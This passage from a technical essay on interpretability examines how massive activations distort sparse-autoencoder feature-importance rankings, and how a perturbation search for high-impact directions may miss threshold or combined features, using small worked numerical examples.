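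*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how this can distort a ranking of features by importance. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, using several random starts for each model. They then set one feature at a time to zero and ranked the features by how much this increased the language model's loss. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50, even though one would expect the most important features to reappear in every run.

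In these layers, 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations lay along a single direction, the first principal component. An SAE can rebuild this component from many different sets of features. Suppose the component has length 120 and lies along the first coordinate. Two features with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with strength 100, add up to $(120, 0)$ because their parts along the second coordinate cancel. Removing the first feature leaves $(60, -80)$, which adds a false signal of $-80$ to the second coordinate. The feature looks important because removing it breaks the cancellation, rather than because it carries content.

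Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction. In the four models they tested, that alone caused 88% to 100% of the damage. When they trained new SAEs with the dominant direction removed, the share of top-50 features that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. The two Gemma-2 models, where the direction accounted for less of the variance, did not have the problem.

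The experiment does not test the perturbation search, and this artefact shouldn't transfer to it directly. The search adds a vector to real activations, whereas the experiment deletes one part of an SAE's reconstruction. The search also measures downstream change by subtracting the unperturbed activations, so a massive activation that stays the same cancels out.

But if a perturbation does alter a massive activation, that change could dominate the objective. A 5% change in a value of 1,000 contributes $50^2 = 2{,}500$ to the squared length, while a change of 1 in each of 1,000 other coordinates contributes only 1,000. The search might then select directions that disturb attention sinks over directions that change the topic. Measuring the downstream change with the dominant direction removed would show whether this happens. Leaving out the first token may be enough to remove that direction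 in some models, but not in all. Delisle and Tan report that it reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but that the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Massive activations are a difficult case for the revised principle as well. They last through many layers, and later computations depend on them, so they are important by almost any causal test. Yet we learn almost nothing from them about what the model is representing. Persistence therefore can't distinguish a meaningful effect from one that only serves the network's internal operation.

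### Important features with small effects

Mack and Turner claim that high-impact directions are important, not that every important direction has a high impact. Important directions with small effects therefore don't contradict their principle, but the search will tend to miss them. The planted arithmetic error, which the search never found, may be an example.

The input-detecting features in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* are another possible example. Filtering them out improved SAE steering by a factor of two to three on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. The network may still use a feature that has a weak effect in such a test. The feature may prepare information for later tokens, matter only in other contexts, or need a second feature to have an effect.

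Suppose a later layer computes

$$\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1.5),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the strengths of two features with orthogonal directions, both absent from the prompt. A perturbation of length 1.5 along either feature has no effect. Split equally between the two, the same length gives $1.5\sqrt2 - 1.5 \approx 0.62$. The search would therefore return the mixture, even though the network has two separate features and needs both. At length 1, even the mixture has no effect.

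This makes the choice of $R$ part of the dispute. Mack and Turner suggest that using a small $R$ and more computation to find different solutions is a better way to find especially important features. They think larger values give more varied but less meaningful behaviours. A small $R$ favours directions with a large effect per unit of length, but it misses features that act only above a threshold or in combination.
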